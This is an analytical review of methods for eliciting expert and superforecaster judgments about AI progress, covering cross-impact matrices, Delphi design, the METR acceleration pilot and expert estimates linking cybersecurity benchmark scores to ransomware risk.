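Three cells are empty, including the effect of automated research on robotics. That gap is surprising, since faster software development would presumably help robots as well as agents. The institute may think the missing effects are small, or it may not have considered them.

All nine effects are also positive, but the drivers could easily slow one another down, for example by competing for the same chips and engineers. If a laboratory moves its best people from robotics to automated research, robotics may slow for a few years even if it gains later. Panellists given the whole matrix would have to consider every cell, and could enter a zero or a negative number.

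### What became of disagreement

Kim and colleagues based their study on patents instead of people's judgments, so they had no spread of opinion to report, but they still made choices on which other researchers might differ. For example, they set every link below 0.2 to zero, a cut-off they acknowledged was arbitrary. Two of the 13 technologies then appeared to have no effect on any other, possibly just because their links fell below the cut-off.

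Kilian and colleagues report that people with a basic knowledge of AI safety gave widely scattered ratings of single conditions, while those with more knowledge stayed closer to the average. The researchers lost this variation when they averaged the scores to make pairs. Keeping it would still not have shown how much respondents disagreed about the pairs. If every respondent gave A and B a 50 per cent chance each, the single ratings would not vary at all, even if half the respondents believed that A makes B certain and the other half believed that A rules B out.

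Only about half as many people rated impact as rated likelihood. Kilian and colleagues suggest that the impact questions were harder because people had to imagine that something had happened and speculate about what would follow. Pairwise questions require the same thing, so pairwise studies may also get fewer responses.

Gerlich designed his third round to finalize the consensus. He reports single percentages, with no interquartile range or other measure of spread. He gives some developments a probability of 100 per cent, including an increase in security risks from AI and quantum computing. Readers can't tell whether all 30 specialists were certain of this or a few had doubts.

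The appliedAI Institute reports disagreement by naming the people who disagree. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects larger versions of current systems and AI-assisted research to be enough to produce very powerful AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models alone will not be enough. Reporting their separate views is more informative than averaging them, but their dispute is about a single driver. People who disagree about whether a new architecture is necessary might still agree on how much it would help robots.

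### One pair as a question for a panel

The appliedAI Institute's claim that better agents lead to better robots would make a useful question, but the organisers first need two developments that judges can check. Most of the institute's thresholds for agents are benchmark scores. Another requires agents to complete tasks that would take a person more than 24 hours, as measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In May 2026, METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so agents could cross this threshold without anyone being able to confirm it.

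The organisers could define the developments like this:

- **A:** By 31 December 2027, an AI agent completes at least half of 50 computer-based projects without human help. Independent judges have chosen the projects in advance, and each would take a skilled person a week.
- **B:** In 2028 or 2029, a humanoid robot on general sale works five eight-hour shifts in a warehouse for which nobody has specially trained it. It completes at least 99 per cent of its tasks without remote control. Staff may change its batteries.

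B rules out remote control because, as the appliedAI Institute notes, many seemingly autonomous demonstrations depend on it. B allows battery changes because most humanoid robots run for only one to four hours, and better planning would not fix that. The institute also uses annual production of 100,000 robots as a sign of acceleration. Production would be easier to check, but it also depends on prices and regulation, so a panellist could accept the institute's reasoning and still expect A to have little effect on production.

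The dates put A before B and leave some time for advances in agents to reach robots. But the institute's own list contains a common cause: better architectures improve both agents and robots. To keep that cause out of the answers, the organisers could write:

> Imagine two futures with the same underlying AI models. In one, developers build software around the models that lets agents achieve A. In the other, they do not, and A does not happen. Everything else is as you would expect. What is the probability of B in each future?

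The wording of the question can make a large difference. Suppose a panellist would ordinarily give B a 40 per cent chance if A happens and 15 per cent if it doesn't, a gap of 25 points. If asked to assume the same models in both futures, the panellist might answer 28 and 22. Only six points of the original gap would then be the effect of the agent software, and the other 19 would come from whatever makes both developments likely.

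The organisers can't test the answers of 28 and 22 with the weighted-average rule, because that rule applies to ordinary conditional probabilities and these answers describe futures in which the organisers have fixed the models. To check for coherence, they also have to ask for the ordinary conditional probabilities.

To estimate the effect of robots on agents, the organisers would need different dates. They would ask whether a robot milestone by the end of 2027 would change the chance of an agent milestone in 2028 or 2029. A full matrix with dated events therefore needs two versions of each development, an early one as a possible cause and a late one as a possible effect.

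### Whether a complete pairwise Delphi on AI exists

In a complete pairwise Delphi, human experts would answer anonymously, in rounds, about every ordered pair in a set of AI developments. None of the four studies reports doing this, and no other published study appears to.

It is hard to be certain which studies asked experts to judge pairs of developments, because the name of a method doesn't reliably show what researchers asked. Koessler and Schuett's overview of earlier work on catastrophic AI risks mentions only one application of cross-impact analysis, the study by Kilian and colleagues, and respondents in that study never judged a cross-impact. A Delphi study that did ask about pairs might be called scenario planning or technology foresight.

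Some lists are too long for a panel to assess every pair. The 47 conditions that Kilian and colleagues used form 2,162 ordered pairs, which would take each panellist 72 hours per round at two minutes per pair. The appliedAI Institute's four drivers would be manageable. Each panellist would give one probability for the early version of each driver and two for each of the 12 ordered pairs. At two minutes per answer, those 28 answers would take just under an hour per round.

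## The 2025 METR pilot on automated AI research and faster progress

In 2025, METR ran a pilot survey on whether automated AI research would speed up AI progress, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the probability of a sharp acceleration before 2029. They also estimated it under several assumptions about what AI systems could do in AI research. Nobody appears to have asked a panel to fill in a full matrix of how AI developments affect one another.

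Superforecasters are people with outstanding forecasting records. Those in the pilot had either finished in the top 2 per cent of a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or predicted accurately on the public site Good Judgment Open. The eight experts had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI progress. Only one had a doctorate in computer science, and METR warned that the group did not represent AI experts in general.

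The pilot was not a Delphi study, since METR describes no feedback and no second round. When METR writes that the two groups "converge", it means their medians are closer when both make a certain assumption than when they make none, which can happen without any forecaster seeing another's answer.

### What counts as a threefold acceleration

METR measured progress in effective compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms in one figure. It compares an earlier AI model with a later one by considering a hypothetical team that has only the algorithms of the earlier model's time and about three months to adapt them to larger machines. The growth in effective compute is the factor by which this team would have to increase its computing power to match the later model. If the later model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance,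 effective compute grew fourfold.

The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This threefold acceleration is a higher bar than it sounds, because growth compounds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power used in training grows four- to fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If computing power grows fourfold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and about three-million-fold in six years. To grow that much in two years, it would have to grow about 1,700-fold a year.

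Both groups of forecasters thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much. If computing power kept growing fourfold a year, algorithms would have to improve about 430-fold a year instead of threefold, which is about five and a half times the old pace on a logarithmic scale.

Because of the dates, a forecaster could count progress made before research was automated as an effect of automation. Any two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by the start of 2027. In METR's summary, AI systems match top human researchers "by 2027". If they did so only late in 2026, nearly all the qualifying periods would begin before automated research did.

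No single benchmark can compare two very different models, so METR left it to a hypothetical panel of experts to decide when such models perform equally well. The panel would judge the models' economic value.

### The medians

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
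| AI exceeds human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Not stated; some were much more sceptical |

METR concluded that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration. The gap between their medians falls from 12 percentage points to 2.5. But the medians don't measure disagreement within each group, which may have been as large as before.

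Cunningham and colleagues later summarised the survey's forecast as an 8–20 per cent chance of acceleration. The two figures are the medians of two groups, not a range of uncertainty, and individual answers varied far more. METR says that participants differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions, and it calls some of its combined figures fragile.

### A median can stand still while most people move

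The medians in the table don't establish that the month-long projects made no difference to the experts, or that they made a large difference to the superforecasters. The eight invented experts below, listed in the same order in each row, have the same medians as the real experts.

| | Answers (per cent) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 2, 5, 8, 19, 21, 30, 50, 60 | 20 |
| AI does better on month-long projects | 12, 15, 20, 20, 21, 45, 70, 80 | 20.5 |
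| Change in points | +10, +10, +12, +1, 0, +15, +20, +20 | +11 |

Six of the eight experts raised their estimates by at least 10 points, and the median change was 11 points. The median estimate rose by only half a point because it depends on the two middle answers, and the experts who gave those answers hardly changed them.

The median forecast can also move when the median change is zero. Suppose the ten superforecasters start at 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 10, 20, 25, 30 and 40 per cent, which gives a median of 8. One of them then goes from 6 to 16 and another from 10 to 30. The median rises to 18, but the other eight haven't changed their answers, so the median change is zero.

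The published medians would therefore be consistent with experts taking the assumption very seriously and superforecasters mostly ignoring it. The Forecasting Research Institute's full write-up covers how each participant's estimate changed, so it is a good starting point for readers who want to know the assumption's effect.

Quartiles are even less reliable with so few people. In the first row of the table, the quartiles are 6.5 and 40, an interquartile range of 33.5 points. That range would fall to 25 points if only the expert who answered 60 had dropped out, and rise to 45 if only the one who answered 8 had. Even if METR had drawn its experts at random from a large population, about one in ten eight-person panels would include nobody whose estimate was in the population's top quarter.

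The median also has a wide margin of error. With eight people drawn at random, the population's median lies between the second-lowest and second-highest answers about 93 per cent of the time. In the invented panel, those answers are 5 and 50 per cent.

### A as a cause and A as evidence

Let A be "AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects" and B the threefold acceleration. P(B|A) might be higher than P(B) for two reasons. A could *cause* B, because the AI systems do research that people would otherwise have done more slowly. Or A could be *evidence* that progress is already fast, in which case B was likely anyway.

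The evidential reading alone can account for the superforecasters' medians. Suppose there are 2,000 equally likely futures. The underlying pace of AI progress is fast in a quarter of them and slow in the rest. Both A and B are more common when the pace is fast, but A has no effect on B.

| Underlying pace | Futures | With A | With A and B | Without A | With B but not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
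| Fast | 500 | 300 | 78 (26%) | 200 | 52 (26%) |
| Slow | 1,500 | 150 | 3 (2%) | 1,350 | 27 (2%) |
| Total | 2,000 | 450 | 81 (18%) | 1,550 | 79 (5%) |

B happens in 26 per cent of the fast futures and 2 per cent of the slow ones, whether or not A does. Overall, B happens in 160 of the 2,000 futures, or 8 per cent. Among the futures with A, it happens in 18 per cent, because two-thirds of them are fast. It would therefore be wrong to attribute any of the rise from 8 to 18 per cent to automated research.

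The most obvious common cause is again spending on computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that growth in this spending has probably driven the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, which A measures. The spending also counts directly towards B, because effective compute includes physical compute.

Forecasters do distinguish the two readings when they explain their forecasts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post about software engineering, reports that AI systems were more useful than its author had expected. It gives this as a reason to expect faster progress that year, because useful systems speed up research, and separately as evidence that AI is closer to other milestones.

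Expert agreement that AI can replace human researchers is even more clearly evidence, since the agreement itself would not speed anything up. But experts are cautious, and by the time they agreed, AI systems might have been able to replace researchers for quite a while. This may be part of why the experts in the pilot reacted so strongly to the assumption of such agreement.

Many forecasters already expected AI to reach the required RE-Bench score by 2027, and news that people expect can't change their forecasts much. A coherent forecaster who gives A a 90 per cent chance and B an 8 per cent chance can't put P(B|A) above 8.9 per cent, however powerful a cause A is. This also makes it harder to interpret the small reaction to RE-Bench, which METR takes as partial support for the idea that performance on longer tasks is a better indicator of whether AI can automate research.

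To separate cause from evidence, organisers can ask for three probabilities:

> 1. What is the probability of B?
> 2. Suppose you learn at the start of 2027 that AI systems have achieved A in a private test. Because of a legal dispute, nobody may use these systems for AI research before 2029. Spending on computing power is whatever you would expect after learning this. What is the probability of B?
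> 3. Suppose everything in question 2 is the same, except that there is no dispute and companies use the systems for AI research as they wish. What is the probability of B?

If a forecaster answers 8, 14 and 18 per cent, the news that A is possible adds six percentage points and the use of the systems adds four. The legal dispute is artificial, and some forecasters may suspect it would slow AI development in other ways, so the organisers should say that it affects nothing else.

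Another option is to ask for the speed-up directly. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, assumes a superhuman AI coder in March 2027. It then estimates how much faster algorithms would improve with AI than with human researchers alone, holding the computing power for training constant so that extra spending on training can't explain the difference.

An advantage of the evidential reading is that researchers can check it if A happens. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey about a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. Respondents predicted the trial's results and how those results would affect their estimates of biological risk. The researchers repeated the survey after respondents had learned the results, so they could compare the predicted estimates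 with the actual ones. Researchers can't check the causal reading this way, because only one of the two futures happens.

### What the forecasters thought they were assuming

The forecasters' written reasons show that they interpreted the same assumption differently. One thought the RE-Bench score very likely, because "superhuman coding" was roughly what they expected anyway. Another gave it at least an even chance, but thought that AI companies would end up training for the test, perhaps unintentionally, and that a high score might not carry over to other work. A third doubted that the benchmark captured novelty and open-ended planning, which seemed important for speeding up research. These three could agree completely about what makes research faster and still give different values for P(B|A).

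Interviews with specialists reveal the same problem. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Some of the systems the researchers imagined were coding assistants that made a researcher several times faster, and others ran complete research projects alone. The researchers largely agreed on the path from assistants to autonomous AI developers but disagreed about what would come next, with those at universities more sceptical of explosive growth. A panel asked only about "automated AI research" would give opinions about all of these systems at once.

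### From acceleration to extreme events

METR also asked whether faster AI progress would lead to upheaval in society. The forecasters gave probabilities for four extreme events. The survey's indicators included a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent, a difference of at least a factor of 36.

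Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them remained. The relative increases were similar, so the absolute increases were very different. For example, doubling an estimate of 20 per cent adds 20 percentage points, while doubling one of 0.4 per cent adds only 0.4.

The groups had partly answered different questions, because the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. But that can't explain much of the 36-fold gap between their estimates. Suppose that extreme events happen only if general intelligence arrives, and that an expert thinks a threefold acceleration makes its arrival 90 per cent likely while a superforecaster thinks 50 per cent. If they agree about everything else, the expert's estimate will be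 only 1.8 times the superforecaster's.

Most of the disagreement must be about what general intelligence could do. The experts expected it to change energy consumption massively. The superforecasters doubted this, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention. In a follow-up survey, researchers could first ask how likely general intelligence is after an acceleration, and then how likely each event is with and without general intelligence. METR wanted to look more closely at the source of this disagreement before surveying more people.

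### What evidence from 2026 adds

The experts and superforecasters had to guess how strongly AI capability feeds back into AI research. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work it out. They asked when progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added researchers or computing power, and found that the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

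For the return to research, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises a model's general ability in one score. Multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, which is the third quantity. The second quantity must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

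Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9 per cent per point. Engineers at Anthropic reported that using Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies showed no clear benefit. Growth of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is probably rising.

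The threshold is also uncertain. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure in the formula, with everything else unchanged, roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. The loop may be close to sustaining itself, but nobody can yet tell whether it has reached the threshold.

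Capability may also feed back into research through research taste, roughly the skill of choosing good experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on this skill. Since GPT-5.2, better taste has made computing power for experiments about 15 per cent more productive for every extra point on the index. That happens to match the threshold, but it applies only to experiments. If they made up half of research effort, the gain would be about 7.5 per cent, and some of it may already be included in the engineers' fourfold figure. *TasteVal* describes its results as naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

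B requires algorithms to improve about five and a half times as fast as before, so even a loop that sustains itself would not necessarily produce B by 2029. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that full automation of AI research would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The median would be enough for B, though the range includes speedups that are too small. Full automation is also a much stronger assumption than success on month-long projects.

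Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an April 2026 report that found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. If the same models also get better at research projects, A and B will tend to occur together even if automated research contributes little to the speed-up, as in the table of 2,000 futures.

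Direct measurement has meanwhile become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that many software developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, so the time they take on each task no longer shows how much AI helps them. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says that people understand much less about how far this will accelerate AI capabilities.

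### A forecast that events overtook during the survey

The facts can also change while forecasters are still answering. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was open from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about METR's 80 per cent time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the record at the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the general public.

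On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. With nearly eight months of the year left, this result was already above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts'.

The panel had a reasonable basis for expecting growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. That is one doubling about every seven months, the rate at which METR's better-known 50 per cent horizon had grown from 2019 to 2025. But the record rises in jumps, when somebody tests a new model, and the 1.5-hour figure was probably out of date when the survey opened. At the same pace from 8 May, the record would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of the year, roughly twice what the experts expected.

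The median expert also gave a 50 per cent chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If the record had stood at 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached eight hours in the second half of 2027. The experts must have expected a sharp slowdown or wanted to allow for one.

Only people who answered in the last three days could have known about the new result, so some of the spread in the pooled answers may come from when people replied. Organisers can check this by recording when each answer arrives and comparing those from before and after such news.

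This matters more for a Delphi panel, because its rounds may take months. If a similar result came out between two rounds, most panellists would raise their estimates, and the organisers might attribute the change to their feedback. Withholding feedback from a randomly chosen group would let them separate the effect of the feedback from that of the new result.

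## Estimates that link AI benchmark scores to cyber risk

AI companies routinely test how well their systems solve cybersecurity problems, but a test score alone doesn't show how much more damage criminals could do with a system. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate how a measured capability, such as solving a particular test problem, affects a quantity in a model of a cyberattack, such as the number of attackers or the chance that one step succeeds.

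METR's survey left it unclear whether forecasters treated A as a cause of B or as evidence for it. The wording here distinguishes the two. Experts imagine that criminals have full access to an AI system. This access changes B, and experts use the score only to judge how capable the system is.

### A pilot with one benchmark and one factor

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) first tried the idea on a single factor, the chance that a criminal group attacking a large company successfully creates and deploys malware. Their benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles that each took the fastest human teams between a few minutes and more than 24 hours to solve.

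The researchers chose five puzzles with fastest solving times between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI system could solve. The experts knew that professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25 per cent.

Nine of the 20 invited experts took part, and seven finished the two-hour online workshop. Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood the question, which left five complete sets of answers. The experts estimated that the AI systems of the time would raise the group's chance of success to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a system able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent.

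### What open discussion changes

Both studies follow the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi method whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts first answer alone, then see and discuss one another's answers. They answer again alone, and the organisers combine the second answers mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts do not have to agree.

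For each puzzle in the pilot, the experts had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half to revise. On the easiest puzzle, the seven published answers ranged from 25 to 75 per cent before the discussion and from 25.5 to 30 per cent after it. One expert changed their answer from 75 to 30 per cent, while the median stayed at 28.

Discussion had a very different effect on the fourth puzzle. The organisers had split the experts into two groups to keep the conversations manageable, and these are the answers of the five experts whose complete sets the researchers kept:

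| | Group A (per cent) | Group B (per cent) | Median of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 55, 40, 60 | 35, 32 | 40 |
| After discussion | 60, 55, 60 | 33, 33 | 55 |

Estimates within each group converged, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. The overall median rose by 15 points because one person in group A moved from 40 to 55. If the organisers had run only one group, they would have reported near-unanimous estimates of about 60 per cent or 33 per cent, depending on the group.

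Murray and colleagues attribute the gap to the arguments each group heard. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a system that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that puzzles are isolated problems while real operations are messy, and that few criminals know how to use AI well.

This explanation is plausible, but the groups already differed by about 16 points in their first estimates for the second puzzle, after only five minutes of discussion, so some of the gap may come from who happened to be in each group. In an ordinary Delphi study, everyone would have read both arguments. The organisers could have found out how much this mattered by showing each group the other's arguments and asking for a third estimate.

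Open discussion also removes anonymity, so Dalkey's worry about the member who talks most applies again. In the main study, superforecasters led the discussion and questioned the experts' reasoning, which may reduce this problem.

### Ten factors and fifty questions

Murray, Quarks and colleagues built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts made the estimates for one of them, a ransomware attack on a small business, in which criminals lock or steal the firm's data and demand payment. The ten factors in that model are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the damage from a successful attack and the chance of success at each step.

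The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, from incident data and expert review. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a test of such reviews. They replaced three of twelve probabilities with false ones and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. He objected to all three. Where they had changed 50 per cent to 85, he suggested 60, but where they had changed 70 to 90, he wrote only that the estimates felt "a little high". The test was fairly easy and involved only one reviewer, who knew to look for errors.

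The team then linked each factor to five tasks, either from Cybench or from BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. This gave 50 combinations of a factor and a capability level. For every combination, the experts answered four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest?

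Nine experts answered the questions in their own time, discussed the main disagreements in an online workshop and then answered them all again. They also wrote down the reasons for their answers.

### Putting different ranges on one footing

Because experts choose their own confidence level, identical ranges can reflect different degrees of certainty. Suppose two experts both give 30 per cent as the lowest plausible value for a step's chance of success, 60 per cent as the highest and 40 per cent as the best guess, but one is 60 per cent confident in this range and the other is 90 per cent confident.

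The simplest remedy is to stretch every range to the same confidence level, say 90 per cent. The first expert's range extends 10 points below the best guess and 20 points above it. Multiplying both distances by 90/60, or 1.5, gives a range from 25 to 70 per cent. The second expert's range stays as it is.

But stretching can produce impossible values. If an expert gives a lowest value of 2 per cent and a best guess of 10 per cent, and is 50 per cent confident in their range, the stretched range starts at −4.4 per cent.

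Murray and colleagues avoid this by fitting a probability curve to each answer. For probabilities they use beta distributions, which can be skewed in either direction but stay between 0 and 100 per cent. If a beta curve peaks at 40 per cent and has 60 per cent of its area between 30 and 60 per cent, then 90 per cent of its area lies between about 17 and 71 per cent. This range is noticeably wider than the first expert's stretched range, mostly at the low end. The method matters most for the least confident experts, whose ranges need the most adjustment.

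Quantities such as damage have no natural upper limit, so the researchers use a related curve, the PERT distribution, with a lower end *a*, a peak *m* and an upper end *b*. Its mean is:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the curve runs from $100,000 to $1.5 million and peaks at a best guess of $200,000, the mean is $400,000. A model that used only best guesses would therefore seriously underestimate the expected damage.

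### How uncertainty passes through the model

The expected damage per year is a product:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The overall chance of success is also found by multiplying the chances at each step, because every step has to work. Experts therefore estimate the chance of success at each step assuming that the attackers have completed the one before. Small changes at each step compound quickly. If AI raises the chance of success at each of five steps from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance of completing all five rises by a factor of about 2.5, from 3.1 to 7.8 per cent.

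Attackers can complete some steps by more than one route, and only one route has to work. For these steps, the model calculates the chance that at least one route succeeds. If two independent routes have success chances of 30 and 40 per cent, both fail in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent of cases, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 58 per cent.

To include the experts' uncertainty in the damage estimate, a program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of annual damage. Its width reflects both each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement among experts, as in the economists' pooled forecasts.

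Using one expert's estimates throughout each run preserves correlations between them that would be lost by averaging each quantity separately. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four quantities in the product and another thinks it changes none of them. The first expert's estimates imply annual damage of 16 times the baseline and the second's imply no change, so the average is 8.5 times the baseline. If the organisers had first averaged each quantity across the two experts, every quantity would have risen by half and the product would have been only 5.1 times the baseline.

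But the program draws each factor independently, which causes the same problem within a single expert's answers. An expert might think it equally likely that AI doubles all four quantities and that it changes none of them. Because the program decides separately whether each quantity doubles, all four double in only one run in 16 instead of half of the runs, and the average is again 5.1 instead of 8.5. The model therefore understates both this expert's uncertainty about the total and the expected damage.

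The factors probably depend on one another. Murray and colleagues note that more attackers might try if the chance of success were higher, but their model doesn't include this. In an online discussion, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of the modellers says they left the dependence out because representing it would require further estimates and the experts already had enough to do.

### How sure the experts were

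Murray and colleagues used the four questions to get a range for every estimate, so they could check whether experts were less sure when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the group's mean. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so evidently only some experts gave noticeably wider ranges when they were further from the group.

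Someone who knows more than the others can be right to be both confident and far from the mean, so a low correlation isn't necessarily a fault. The positive correlations may also be partly an artefact of the units, because estimates in dollars have much wider ranges, and lie much further from the mean, than probabilities do. This difference would raise the correlation unless the researchers first put the factors on a common scale.

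The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues point out that both patterns could be explained by the fact that probabilities can't exceed 100 per cent. A step that succeeds 60 per cent of the time without AI can't become twice as likely to succeed, while the number of attackers could rise tenfold.

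A good deal of disagreement survived the workshop. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, calculated that the dispersion of the experts' answers fell from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second, so about three-quarters of it remained. (Fritz was also one of the authors of the original study.)

Mean total damage lies above the interquartile range. Fewer than a quarter of the simulated outcomes exceed the mean, but they are large enough to pull it up.

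### The workload

Each expert had to give 50 sets of answers in the first round, or 200 numbers with written reasons, and revisit them all in the second. At the pilot's pace of ten minutes per question, not counting discussion, two rounds would take more than eight hours, and the pilot asked for only one number per question rather than four. The study took weeks or months of the experts' spare time. Few people know both AI and cybersecurity well, and only nine of the 43 people the researchers approached agreed to take part.

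Fatigue may have affected some of the experts' answers. One expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks linked to a factor. Another, who may have overlooked the baseline, gave a value only a third as large.

The researchers had already cut the number of questions. They used one benchmark per factor, because combining five levels of one benchmark with five of another would have increased the number of sets from 50 to 250. They also didn't ask how the factors affect one another. Ten factors form 90 ordered pairs, so asking about each pair at five capability levels would have added 450 questions.

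Finally, they left out any factor that already had at least an 85 per cent probability without AI. This is sensible for a single step, because raising its probability from 85 to 100 per cent increases the overall chance of success by at most 18 per cent. But if an attack has three such steps, omitting all of them could miss an increase of up to 63 per cent.

### Replacing the experts with a language model

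Even with these savings, human experts could cover only one of the nine models. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented experts. When they compared its answers with human ones on the ransomware model, its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 per cent.

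Because total risk is the product of three quantities, low estimates compound. If each estimate were 70 per cent too low, the estimated total would be 97 per cent too low. In some comparisons, the increase in total risk was more than ten times larger with the human estimates than with the generated ones.

The generated ranges caused another problem. In two of the nine models, giving criminals the best AI systems of October 2025 appeared to *reduce* the expected damage. According to the generated explanations, unreliable tools could slow skilled attackers down, which is possible. But the language model also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even if the best guess rises. In the earlier damage example, if the best guess rises from 200,000 to 220,000 dollars but the range shrinks to 150,000–400,000, the mean falls from 400,000 to about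 238,000.

Lorenz and Fritz reran both human studies with simulated panels of five. On the pilot's questions, a panel based on GPT-5.1 differed from human group A by 5 points on average, and one based on Claude Opus 4.1 differed by 12.8. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6, so a simulated panel that matches one group must be far from the other. This makes agreement with human experts a weak test.

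They also tested simulated panellists on benchmark results with known answers. The panellists' average estimates were accurate, but their ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Generated ranges are therefore a poor substitute for experts' own estimates of uncertainty.

Simulated panels seem more useful for finding badly worded questions. Both of Lorenz and Fritz's panels estimated much lower ransom payments than the human experts did. According to the briefing, 30 per cent of victims pay, and the payment is 550,000 dollars when they do. The question was about the amount paid when a victim pays, but four of the five panellists in each panel started from the product of the two figures, 165,000 dollars per attack. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel's answers were within 6 per cent of the human median. A trial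 run like this costs little and could reveal such problems before experts spend weeks on a questionnaire.

### What a benchmark score is worth as evidence

Group B's objection in the pilot applies to the whole approach. Experts have to estimate success in real attacks from solved puzzles, and nobody has measured how the two are related. Murray and colleagues suggest that the largest uncertainty about AI risks may come more from not knowing which measurements matter than from missing measurements. Some factors also have no closely matching benchmark. For example, the researchers had none for tricking people into giving up access, so they used scores on technical tasks instead.

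The difficulty of a puzzle is also hard to define. A puzzle with a fastest human time of two hours may be tedious or require obscure knowledge. After discussing the second puzzle, one expert in the pilot put the attackers' chance of success at 45 per cent. For the third, which had taken people about three times as long, the same expert answered 40 per cent and said that it required less creativity. The expert had judged the puzzle instead of the AI system. The question assumed that the third puzzle was the hardest one the system could solve, so the system should have been at least as useful as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave some lower estimates for harder tasks.

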